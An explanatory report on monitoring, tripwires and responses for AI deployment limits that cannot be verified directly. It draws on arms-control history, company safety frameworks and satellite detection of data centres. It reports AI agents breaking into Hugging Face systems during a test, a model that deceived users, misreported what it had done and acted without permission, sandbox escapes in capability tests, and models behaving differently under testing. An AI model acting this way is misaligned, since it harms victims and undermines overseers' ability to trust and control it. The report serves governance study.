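# Monitoring, tripwires and responses for limits on AI deployment that cannot be directly verified

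## What a limit on AI deployment is, and why compliance can be hard to see

A limit on AI deployment is a rule, pledge or understanding that restricts how a state or a company may use an artificial intelligence (AI) system after its training. Governments impose such limits on companies, companies adopt them voluntarily, and rival states have begun to discuss them. The most important pair of rivals is the United States and China, whose presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026. Their governments then confirmed plans for an official dialogue on AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the dialogue to be a modest exchange of technical practice, while Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, wants it to place some constraints on both countries.

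Under a limit on AI deployment, each side needs to know whether the other is complying. Arms control has worked best where the forbidden object is large and distinctive, and most uses of AI are neither. States and regulators therefore have to rely on less direct means: warning signs agreed in advance, information from inside and outside the other party's facilities, hotlines, and responses that get stronger as evidence of a violation builds up.

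### Development, release and internal use

Development is building an AI system, especially training it. Deployment is putting the trained system to use, whether for the public, inside the developer's own organisation, or in a government or military. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is already performing tasks and producing value, unlike one still being developed.

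Internal systems often run with fewer restrictions than public ones. Companies commonly use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research, and may let them read proprietary code, launch training runs or call on other AI systems. Internal systems don't attract the user reports, independent tests, press coverage and competitor attention that public products do, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, ranks these systems as the least transparent to the AI research community. State secrecy further limits what outsiders can learn about military and intelligence uses.

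Deployment is also becoming harder to separate from development, because a company can use its current model to write code and run experiments for the next one. A limit that applies only at public release would not cover that work. On Kwon and Casper's reading, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US legislators introduced in September 2025, has this gap because its enforcement provisions apply only once a company releases a system externally. The European Union's AI Act appears to also cover systems that a provider puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for scientific research.

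### Four kinds of limit

Some limits specify which systems may run. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved US users.

Others fix the purposes a system may serve. An example is the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, which, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, appeared in no written statement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's word for AI.)

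A limit can also depend on the scale of deployment. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the hypothetical example of a rule that developers must test how much a powerful model would help someone seeking weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. They count a deployment as large-scale if it occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. This threshold spares small users from intrusive checks, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model (one near the limit of current capability) may be dangerous even when few copies are running.

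Finally, a limit can require safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that block sensitive queries about cybersecurity and biology, and a government could make similar safeguards a condition of release.

A single agreement may combine all of these limits, but breaches of them leave very different traces. Breaching a scale limit takes chips and electricity roughly in proportion to the size of the breach. Switching off a safeguard, or using a permitted system for a forbidden purpose, may change nothing that anyone outside the building could measure.

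### Three tests for a verifiable line

A limit is a verifiable line if another party could see it being crossed, tell the crossing apart from permitted activity, and detect it in time to act. A limit can pass one of these tests and fail another, as has happened in missile control.

A missile silo passes all three. It is large and fixed in place, it looks like nothing in the civilian economy, and it takes long enough to build that satellites can photograph the construction repeatedly. Long-range military rockets were once harder to distinguish from civilian ones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a missile freeze in 1964. American satellites could already see the main Soviet launch facilities, but the Soviet military and space programme used the same boosters and pads. The United States therefore asked for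 extensive on-site inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the military missiles stood in hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and flew from well-known sites with extensive supporting infrastructure. American analysts could now tell the two apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in that decade's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

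*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls a large training run a "reasonably visible industrial event", since it needs thousands of advanced chips along with power, cooling and networking. Telling a forbidden run from permitted work is harder, because the same cluster may serve commercial products, research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, a monitor may need to know how many chips there are, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. A run can generate evidence before the model is finished, but monitors who discover it only after the developer has trained and copied the model are too late to prevent anything.

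Even the visible part is shrinking as technology changes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, and that a state trying to evade a ban would probably do this. More efficient algorithms also allow a training run below the threshold to produce a model that the threshold was meant to prevent.

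A deployed AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can fail every test. Suppose two states each allow agents to search their own networks for weaknesses but not the other's. The permitted and forbidden agents may be the same program with different targets. Four features of AI make such a limit hard to police.

A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, which can be copied and run by anyone who has the file and enough chips. Scher and Thiergart conclude that checking many rules on deployment would require knowing about every running copy. They find it promising to secure the weights so well that they cannot leave a particular data centre, and then monitor that data centre closely. This approach cannot work for models whose developers publish the weights. MacCarthy and Schonander note that users can download and alter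 such models without the developer's knowledge, and that nearly all of China's models are open in this way.

The same chips can also be used for both permitted and forbidden work. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and from outside a data centre, inference for a customer helpline looks much like inference for a cyberattack. Baker and colleagues observe that testing a company's public products would miss non-public operations, such as disinformation farms and unsafe research, and that a dishonest operator might recognise the tester and give doctored answers. Small deployments are even harder to detect. Their power use can fall within a meter's margin of error, and they need so few people that a whistleblower may never come forward.

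Capability also grows gradually. A company can retrain an internal system on its own data, connect it to another tool, or give it more computing time for each answer. Daley notes that this last step can add new abilities without a new training run. Public products come in versions, but Kwon and Casper find that internal systems lack such natural checkpoints, so it is unclear when to reassess them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires providers to reassess the riskiest models when their capabilities change materially, but lets providers decide what counts as material. If nobody can tell when a system crossed the line, it is unclear what "in time" means.

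Lastly, many rules concern an organisation's internal procedures, such as requiring staff to test a model before using it or a person to approve each action of a certain type. The result may not show whether they did so. Two American state laws illustrate how little information even domestic authorities receive. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address internal use explicitly, but Kwon and Casper find that the laws do not define key terms such as "extensively", that regulators receive summaries of risk without the underlying test data, and that neither law provides for independent verification. A state government can at least legislate for more access to a company within its reach, but the American and Chinese governments have no such power over laboratories in each other's countries.

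### Why some technologies were easier to control

Vaynman and Volpe explain the uneven record of arms control with two variables. One is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on physical appearance, whether the two uses are developed separately, where and how states deploy them, and how fast one can be converted into the other. An agreement needs more monitoring when the uses are harder to tell apart.

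Integration is the breadth of a technology's use across the armed forces and civilian industry. Cheap technologies with many uses score high. An inspector who examines a highly integrated technology learns a good deal about matters outside the agreement, and this raises the price of transparency in lost security. The two variables together give four situations:

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
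|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Few obstacles. Long-range missiles from 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Much monitoring needed, but tolerable. Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Wide use** | Inspections reveal too much, but states need fewer of them. Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or on restricted inspections | "Dead zone". Cyber weapons, drones from 2006, space technology from 1970: no agreements |

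Nuclear technology is a useful comparison for AI. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so states could not tell from a distance which purpose a plant served. They still accepted inspectors, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute to the isolation of nuclear facilities, because a tour of a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

Military uses of space technology became harder to detect over time, the opposite of what happened with rockets. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear and other strategic weapons in orbit but had no verification provisions, because the United States expected its own intelligence to detect them. After the Apollo programme, crewed spaceflight turned to space stations and the American Space Shuttle. Their manoeuvres close to other spacecraft made military uses harder to spot, since a craft able to repair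 a satellite could also sabotage one. The Soviet Union asked for the shuttle to be included in a ban on anti-satellite systems. The United States said the shuttle would never be used that way, but struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to check. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 ended without a ban.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join the dead zone because any sign of military purpose would lie deep in the code and AI is spreading through armies and economies at once. The historical pattern behind this forecast is fairly strong. They examined 24 technologies over 29 periods, and by their own coding, 23 periods strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. But the dead zone contains only five cases, and AI is not among them. The theory also deliberately holds monitoring capability constant.

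More optimistic researchers disagree with them about that assumption. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort, using special-purpose devices in data centres and a jointly verified facility for confidential checks. Even then, they expect only limited verifiability for AI-enabled weapons. Their forecast depends on equipment that states have not yet built or installed, so it offers little help to an agreement made in 2026. It does suggest that no single verdict on verifiability fits all AI, since a training cluster has much in common with an enrichment plant, while an agent on ordinary servers is much closer to a cyber weapon.

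For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capability, so that states monitor the effects of an action rather than possession of the technology. Vaynman and Volpe admit that a state can then respond only after the damage is done.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring is collecting information about whether a party is keeping to a limit. Verification is judging from that information, against an agreed standard, whether the party has complied. Some writers, including Harack and colleagues, use "verification" for the whole process. Better instruments do not settle how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from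 seismology. Daley treats both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Enforcement means penalising a party that breaches the agreement or stopping the forbidden activity. In nuclear control, separate bodies handle verification and enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects, judges compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues make the same conceptual distinction for AI but do not propose which organisations should do the checking. They note that some hardware would combine the two functions, such as a chip that blocks forbidden work. They add that if a party obstructs an inspection, its real offence may never come to light, so an agreement can make the obstruction itself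 a violation.

These activities have to work as a sequence when no verifiable line exists. The parties first agree on a sign that matters, such as an undeclared cluster of chips or an intrusion by an AI agent that appears to come from the other side's territory. The sign is a tripwire if it triggers an agreed step. The parties then look for it using satellites, intelligence services, devices in data centres, auditors or insiders, any of which can miss a breach or raise a false alarm. Because the sign is only indirect evidence, the next step is an inquiry, which can be a question over a hotline, a request for records or a visit. The response depends on what the inquiry finds, and can range from closer inspection to the loss of trade privileges. A false alarm can lead directly to a penalty if the parties skip the inquiry. They also need to agree on responses beforehand, so that the side that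 discovers a breach doesn't have to devise a response during a crisis.

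## Tripwires: observable signs that trigger an agreed step

Tripwires suit limits that can't be directly verified, because a sign can trigger the agreed step without proving a breach. They depend heavily on good drafting, since a vague sign or an optional step leaves both sides free to argue about whether to act.

### The five parts of a tripwire

The indicator is what the parties watch, such as a model's skill at finding flaws in software. The threshold is the level of the indicator that triggers the step, which is the action the parties have agreed to take. The measurement is the procedure for finding the indicator's level, including who carries it out and how often. Somebody also has to decide whether the indicator has crossed the threshold.

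OpenAI has published two tripwires in enough detail to show all five parts. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, describes one that depends on what a model is able to do. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the other, which depends on how a model behaves during training or testing.

| | Critical cyber capability | Alarm during training and testing |
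|---|---|---|
| **Indicator** | A model's ability to attack computer systems | Signs that a model is breaking out of its permitted limits |
| **Threshold** | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | A likely violation of a critical security boundary |
| **Measurement** | Automated tests, with deeper expert studies where the company's safety group asks for them | Detectors that read the model's internal activity, followed by automated investigators |
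| **Step** | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Alert staff, who pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive or a delegate, on the safety group's advice; the board may reverse the decision | The safety, security and research teams |

The two rules treat doubt in opposite ways. Under the capability rule, test scores feed into a "holistic judgment", so a high score does not settle the matter by itself. Under the training rule, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue. That caution takes extra compute, and OpenAI estimates the overhead of its monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors.

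Rival governments would have to agree on the same five points, and the hardest would probably be who decides whether a tripwire has been crossed. If the inspected party both measures and decides, the monitoring party has to take its word, but if the monitoring party can decide alone, it can claim a crossing that never happened. One possible compromise is to let either side trigger a question or a request for records, and to require a joint finding for any stronger step.

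### Four kinds of sign

Test results are the most direct sign of danger, since they measure what a model can do. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe a voluntary framework with tripwires of this kind, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line adds protections and oversight before going further, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing the model. One red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring harmful biological agents, and the framework lists the benchmarks developers should use to check for it.

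Test results are hard to rely on because the developer usually runs the tests in private, and a rival government learns only what the developer publishes. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

Signs of scale include the number of chips in use, the electricity they draw, the computation used to train a model, and the number of people with access to it. Zhang and colleagues report that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, providers define "trigger points" by training compute, stage of development or user access, and run a lighter round of tests at each one. Outsiders are more likely to be able to see scale than test scores. But scale is only a rough guide to danger, so a scale threshold is better used to prompt a closer look than to justify a penalty.

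A tripwire can be the observed behaviour of an AI system or its operator, such as an agent trying to leave its test environment or attacking a foreign network. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. An attack is harder to explain away than a test score, but by then the system is already doing harm or trying to, and the victim may not know whose system it was.

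The last kind of sign is a refusal of agreed access, such as when the inspected party blocks a visit, withholds a log or switches off a monitoring device. The monitoring party can recognise a refusal without understanding the AI system, and Baker and colleagues' idea of treating obstruction as a violation in its own right would make it a tripwire. For this to be fair, the agreement has to list what the monitoring party may ask for, how quickly the other side must answer, and which reasons for refusing are legitimate. Otherwise a government could demand its rival's trade secrets and treat the refusal as a violation.

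An agreement can chain several kinds of tripwire together. Suppose two states agree that an undeclared cluster above a certain size triggers a formal question, that the owner has 14 days to answer, and that silence counts as a refusal of access. The cluster is weak evidence, because it may be a commercial data centre that somebody forgot to declare. A state with an innocent explanation can easily give it, so two weeks of silence adds considerably to the suspicion.

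### The military meaning of the word

Military planners use "tripwire" for a small force stationed where an attacker would have to fight it. Reiter and Poast's *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) defines such a force as one too small to stop an attack or slow it significantly. Its purpose is to commit the country that sent it. The American strategist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for such forces in 1966, using the garrison in West Berlin as his example. Some 7,000 American soldiers could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but Schelling argued that their deaths would have made it impossible for the United States to stay out of the war. His argument does not depend on the soldiers detecting an attack. Glenn Snyder, another deterrence theorist, pointed out in 1961 that a Soviet invasion would be obvious without any tripwire.

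Reiter and Poast doubt that small forces deter attacks. A government can decline to avenge its dead if a war looks too damaging. The United States withdrew its peacekeepers after losing troops in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation in October 1941 when German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men. Surveys have given mixed results on whether soldiers' deaths make people more willing to support intervention. An attacker may also seize its objective before reinforcements arrive, betting that the defender won't fight to take it back.

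Even the Berlin case is weaker than it once seemed. Reiter and Poast cite archives, opened since Schelling wrote, which indicate that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade West Berlin, so the garrison had no attack to deter. But the archives would also contain no such plans if the garrison was so strong a deterrent that nobody suggested invading. Reiter and Poast also cite Korea as evidence that troop numbers matter. North Korea did not attack in 1949, when a substantial American force was in the South, but did in 1950, when only a small one remained. Much else changed between those dates, including the communist victory in China, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of troop numbers. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, defends the opposing view with a theory that nationalism commits a country to respond even when it has lost only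 a small force.

Both of Reiter and Poast's doubts also apply to AI agreements. A government or company that has promised to act may find reasons not to when the time comes, and a forbidden model that a state has already trained and copied is a fait accompli.

### How much a single alarm proves

Alarms are often false, even when the detection system is good. Suppose that the chance of a breach in any quarter is 2%, that monitoring catches 90% of breaches, and that it raises a false alarm in 5% of the quarters without one. These figures are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. In 1,000 such quarters the results would be, on average:

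| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breach** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| **No breach** | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **Total** | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 alarms, only 18 come from real breaches, which is about 27%. In general, if *p* is the chance of a breach, *d* the detection probability and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm means a breach is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

False alarms outnumber real ones because compliance is much more common than breach. A state that punished its rival after every alarm would be wrong nearly three times out of four. An inquiry does much less harm if the alarm is false, and it can supply the missing evidence. If a second, independent check has the same error rates and also comes back positive, the chance of a breach rises from 27% to about 87%. The second check must be independent because two satellites photographing the same innocent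 building project can both raise a false alarm for the same reason.

More sensitive detectors don't necessarily help. If raising detection to 99% also raised the false-alarm rate to 15%, only about 12% of alarms would indicate a real breach. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% while keeping detection at 90% would raise that share to about 65%. False alarms also become more likely as more sites are monitored. With ten sites and a 5% quarterly false-alarm rate at each, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm every quarter, even if everyone complies.

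The result depends just as much on how likely a breach seemed beforehand. A government that puts the chance at 20% instead of 2% would conclude from the same alarm that a breach is 82% likely. Two governments can therefore disagree in good faith about what an alarm means. If they have already agreed that an alarm leads to an inquiry, they can start one without first settling how much they trust each other.

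OpenAI faces a commercial version of this problem with GPT-6 Astra, a model whose safeguards stop tasks that look dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that these safeguards may flag legitimate activity, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the system may ask the user to review a flagged action before continuing, but in software that connects to the model directly, the task stops. Either response is tolerable after a false alarm because the user can try again, which is not true of a trade sanction or a military alert.

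### How early the threshold has to sit

A tripwire placed exactly at the point of danger goes off too late if the response takes any time. How much earlier it has to sit depends on the speed of progress and of the response. If a measured capability doubles every *T* months and the response takes *R* months, the capability will double *R*/*T* times while the response is under way. To finish in time, the parties must therefore start when the capability stands at

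2^(−*R*/*T*)

of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of four months and a response that takes two, the threshold belongs at about 71% of the danger level. If the response takes six months, it has to come down to about 35%.

*R* covers the delays in testing and deciding as well as the response itself. Suppose that new safeguards take two months to install, but the developer tests its models only every three months and then needs a month to interpret the results and decide. In the worst case, the model crosses the threshold the day after a test, and the full delay is six months. More frequent testing would allow a higher threshold with no loss of safety.

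Errors in the other terms matter too. If the parties set the threshold at 35% and the doubling time then falls from four months to three, they have four and a half months instead of six. Tests can also understate what a model can do, because users may later find better tools or methods for drawing out its abilities. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time test as a lower bound. If a test reveals only 80% of a model's true capability, the parties have to lower the measured threshold from 35% to 28%.

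However, a low threshold brings back the problem of false alarms because it flags more harmless systems. Using two thresholds can ease this problem. Crossing the lower one leads to more testing, and crossing the higher one leads to a burdensome restriction. The yellow and red lines in the Shanghai framework follow this pattern.

The formula assumes steady growth on a scale where "half as capable" has a definite meaning. The number of exploits a model can write in a day might be such a scale, but OpenAI's Critical level is not, because 35% of it has no defined meaning. OpenAI's dates still give a rough idea of the time available. The company deployed the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, in February 2026, and by 7 August it could no longer rule out that a successor was Critical. To be ready by then, a response that needed more than six months would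 have had to begin before the High model was deployed.

### From "tripwire capabilities" to company rules

Companies began to publish tripwires for AI capabilities in late 2023, together with promises about what they would do on reaching them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed a method for choosing these thresholds. He started from the if-then commitment: if a model has capability X (the tripwire), then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. At the time, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed policies of this sort, but none had explained how it chose its thresholds.

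Karnofsky set out five criteria for a tripwire capability. It should be part of a plausible route to harm. The protections against it should be difficult enough to need advance planning, because a company can adopt easy ones straight away. Without those protections, the capability should carry a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or at least a nontrivial chance of one costing more than $100 billion. Its description should be precise enough to guide the design of a test. Finally, it should be a capability that might arrive fairly soon.

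He then sketched six candidates. Two concerned chemical and biological weapons: guiding a non-expert through producing and releasing one, and helping a moderately resourced state build far more damaging ones. Two concerned cyber operations: greatly strengthening a moderately resourced state's hacking, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws. The last two were making mass persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research.

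Karnofsky's most useful idea for drafting tripwires today is the "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that a developer could run in practice. For the weapons threshold, a developer might test whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Karnofsky warned that the companies' tests were much easier than the dangerous tasks they stood for. It was reassuring when a model failed an easy test, but once models began to pass, the results would no longer show how close the danger was, and vague thresholds would give companies wide discretion over what to test next. He did not try to solve enforcement, transparency or accountability.

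OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below with protections in place. The 2025 version replaced the score with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but gave no figure for what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, found the rules for High models similarly vague, saying it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the protections against misuse.

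### The Astra decisions

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to test the Critical rule. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, and it extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. By 18 August, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

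OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first of its models to be classified that way. The evidence supports Karnofsky's warning about easy tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra escaped the browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the host computer, and in the operating system it raised an ordinary user's privileges to full control. OpenAI based its decision on all this evidence together.

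In the same post, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It planned to release the model widely soon, but to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It had already restarted the large training run on 28 August. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests that OpenAI had disguised to get past the model's defences, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

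OpenAI's rule requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and whether the tripwire worked depends on how one reads that rule. On a generous reading, OpenAI did more than it had promised. It acted when the Critical level was only a possibility, three and a half weeks before the formal finding, and it wrote stricter requirements and stopped whatever failed to meet them. On a stricter reading, a company that cannot rule out the Critical level should stop all work on the model until the new standard is ready, and OpenAI never reported doing so. The 2025 framework contains detailed security controls for High models but none for Critical ones, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. On 18 August it still described the update as future work, and its September post linked to the April 2025 version.

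An outsider can't settle the question from the published record, because OpenAI wrote the rule, ran most of the tests, chose the requirements and judged that it had met them. It also said the problem was solved at the same time as it formally declared that the threshold had been crossed.

The next decision was not based on a published capability threshold. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done, and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model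 "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, cites the decision as an example of taking more time to meet the company's safety standards. It explains that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

### Triggers that their owner can reinterpret

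In both Astra decisions, OpenAI used its discretion to delay or restrict a product that it wanted to sell. This is some evidence against the view that a company will always interpret its own rules in its favour. But both decisions came within three months of the Hugging Face attack, when the company was under unusual scrutiny, so they are little evidence of what it would do under less scrutiny or if a competitor were about to overtake it.

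In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the equivalent of OpenAI's framework, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception for competitive pressure. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

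Such exceptions make sense for a single company, since a pause by one developer may achieve little if the others carry on, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the tripwire. A Chinese official who read OpenAI's framework in July 2026 could have predicted that a Critical finding would bring some response, but not that most of the response would come before the finding or that the company would keep working on the model. The official also could not have predicted from the framework that OpenAI would shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Acting more strictly than the rule requires may be good for safety, but it still makes the company's behaviour hard for a rival to predict.

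Several changes would leave less room for interpretation. The parties can name a test and a score in advance, as long as they replace the test when models approach a perfect score. They can make the agreed step automatic unless someone proves the alarm false, as OpenAI does with its 30-minute rule. They can require advance notice of any amendment and exempt systems already under test from it, so nobody can move a threshold just as a model is about to cross it. The most important change would be to give the final decision, or at least a veto, to somebody outside the organisation that gains from continuing.

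Domestic law has moved a short way in this direction. Zhang and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework that applies parts of its internal rules to the Californian and European requirements. A regulator can now compare a company's conduct with its published framework, though the company still writes much of it.

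Shared thresholds would also give developers less competitive reason to reinterpret a rule. OpenAI has proposed such thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each threshold before going further, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The company has not yet said where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass the check.

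## What a rival can detect from outside

Governments can monitor each other's AI industries without permission, so they can do it before an agreement exists and after one collapses. They can use their own satellites, signals intelligence and similar tools, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means. For AI, they can also use civilian sources, including trade records, company accounts and published models.

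### Satellite images

The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation with an open database of large AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that how much electricity its computers use. They divide this by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips, then convert the result into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance.

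Estimating a site's power from its cooling equipment can be very accurate. At a Google site in Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But Epoch first estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 MW probably uses between 71 and 140 MW.

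Estimating computing capacity from power adds another error, because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at 946 MW and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses about two and a half times as much power for each H100-equivalent. A 10 MW building could hold about 11,800 H100-equivalents if its chips were as efficient as those in Memphis, but only about 4,800 if they were as efficient as those at Horinger.

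Horinger also shows how much warning satellites can give. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Epoch inferred this from the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave in satellite images. A second building was nearly complete in February 2025, but in March 2026 a crane still stood over it and no vapour rose from its cooling towers. Epoch counted it as operational only in May, when the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. The images revealed the project early but gave only a rough idea of when each building would start work. Epoch's chip estimates also rely on a published occupancy rate for the area's server racks, which the inspected party would have a reason to falsify under an agreement.

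Public coverage of AI data centers has grown quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By late November 2026, the database had 96 sites, whose computers could draw a total of 15.1 GW. On 3 December, Epoch estimated that the database covered 46% of global AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch can calculate this share only because it separately estimates total compute from chip sales.

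For an agreement between the United States and China, the 46% figure makes detection from open sources look better than it is. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. American local governments often publish building and air-quality permits online, which Chinese analysts can read as easily as Epoch can. American intelligence agencies may know far more about Chinese sites than Epoch does, but their coverage is secret.

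### Small and hidden sites

Satellites work much less well for small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare how sites of different sizes look from above:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Unusual for such a small building |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Much like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
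| **100** | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for detection at about 10 MW. The researcher Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. Four sites in one study are limited evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a more determined search might find smaller ones. The limit also assumes that nobody is hiding data centres. If a state is, they conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out.

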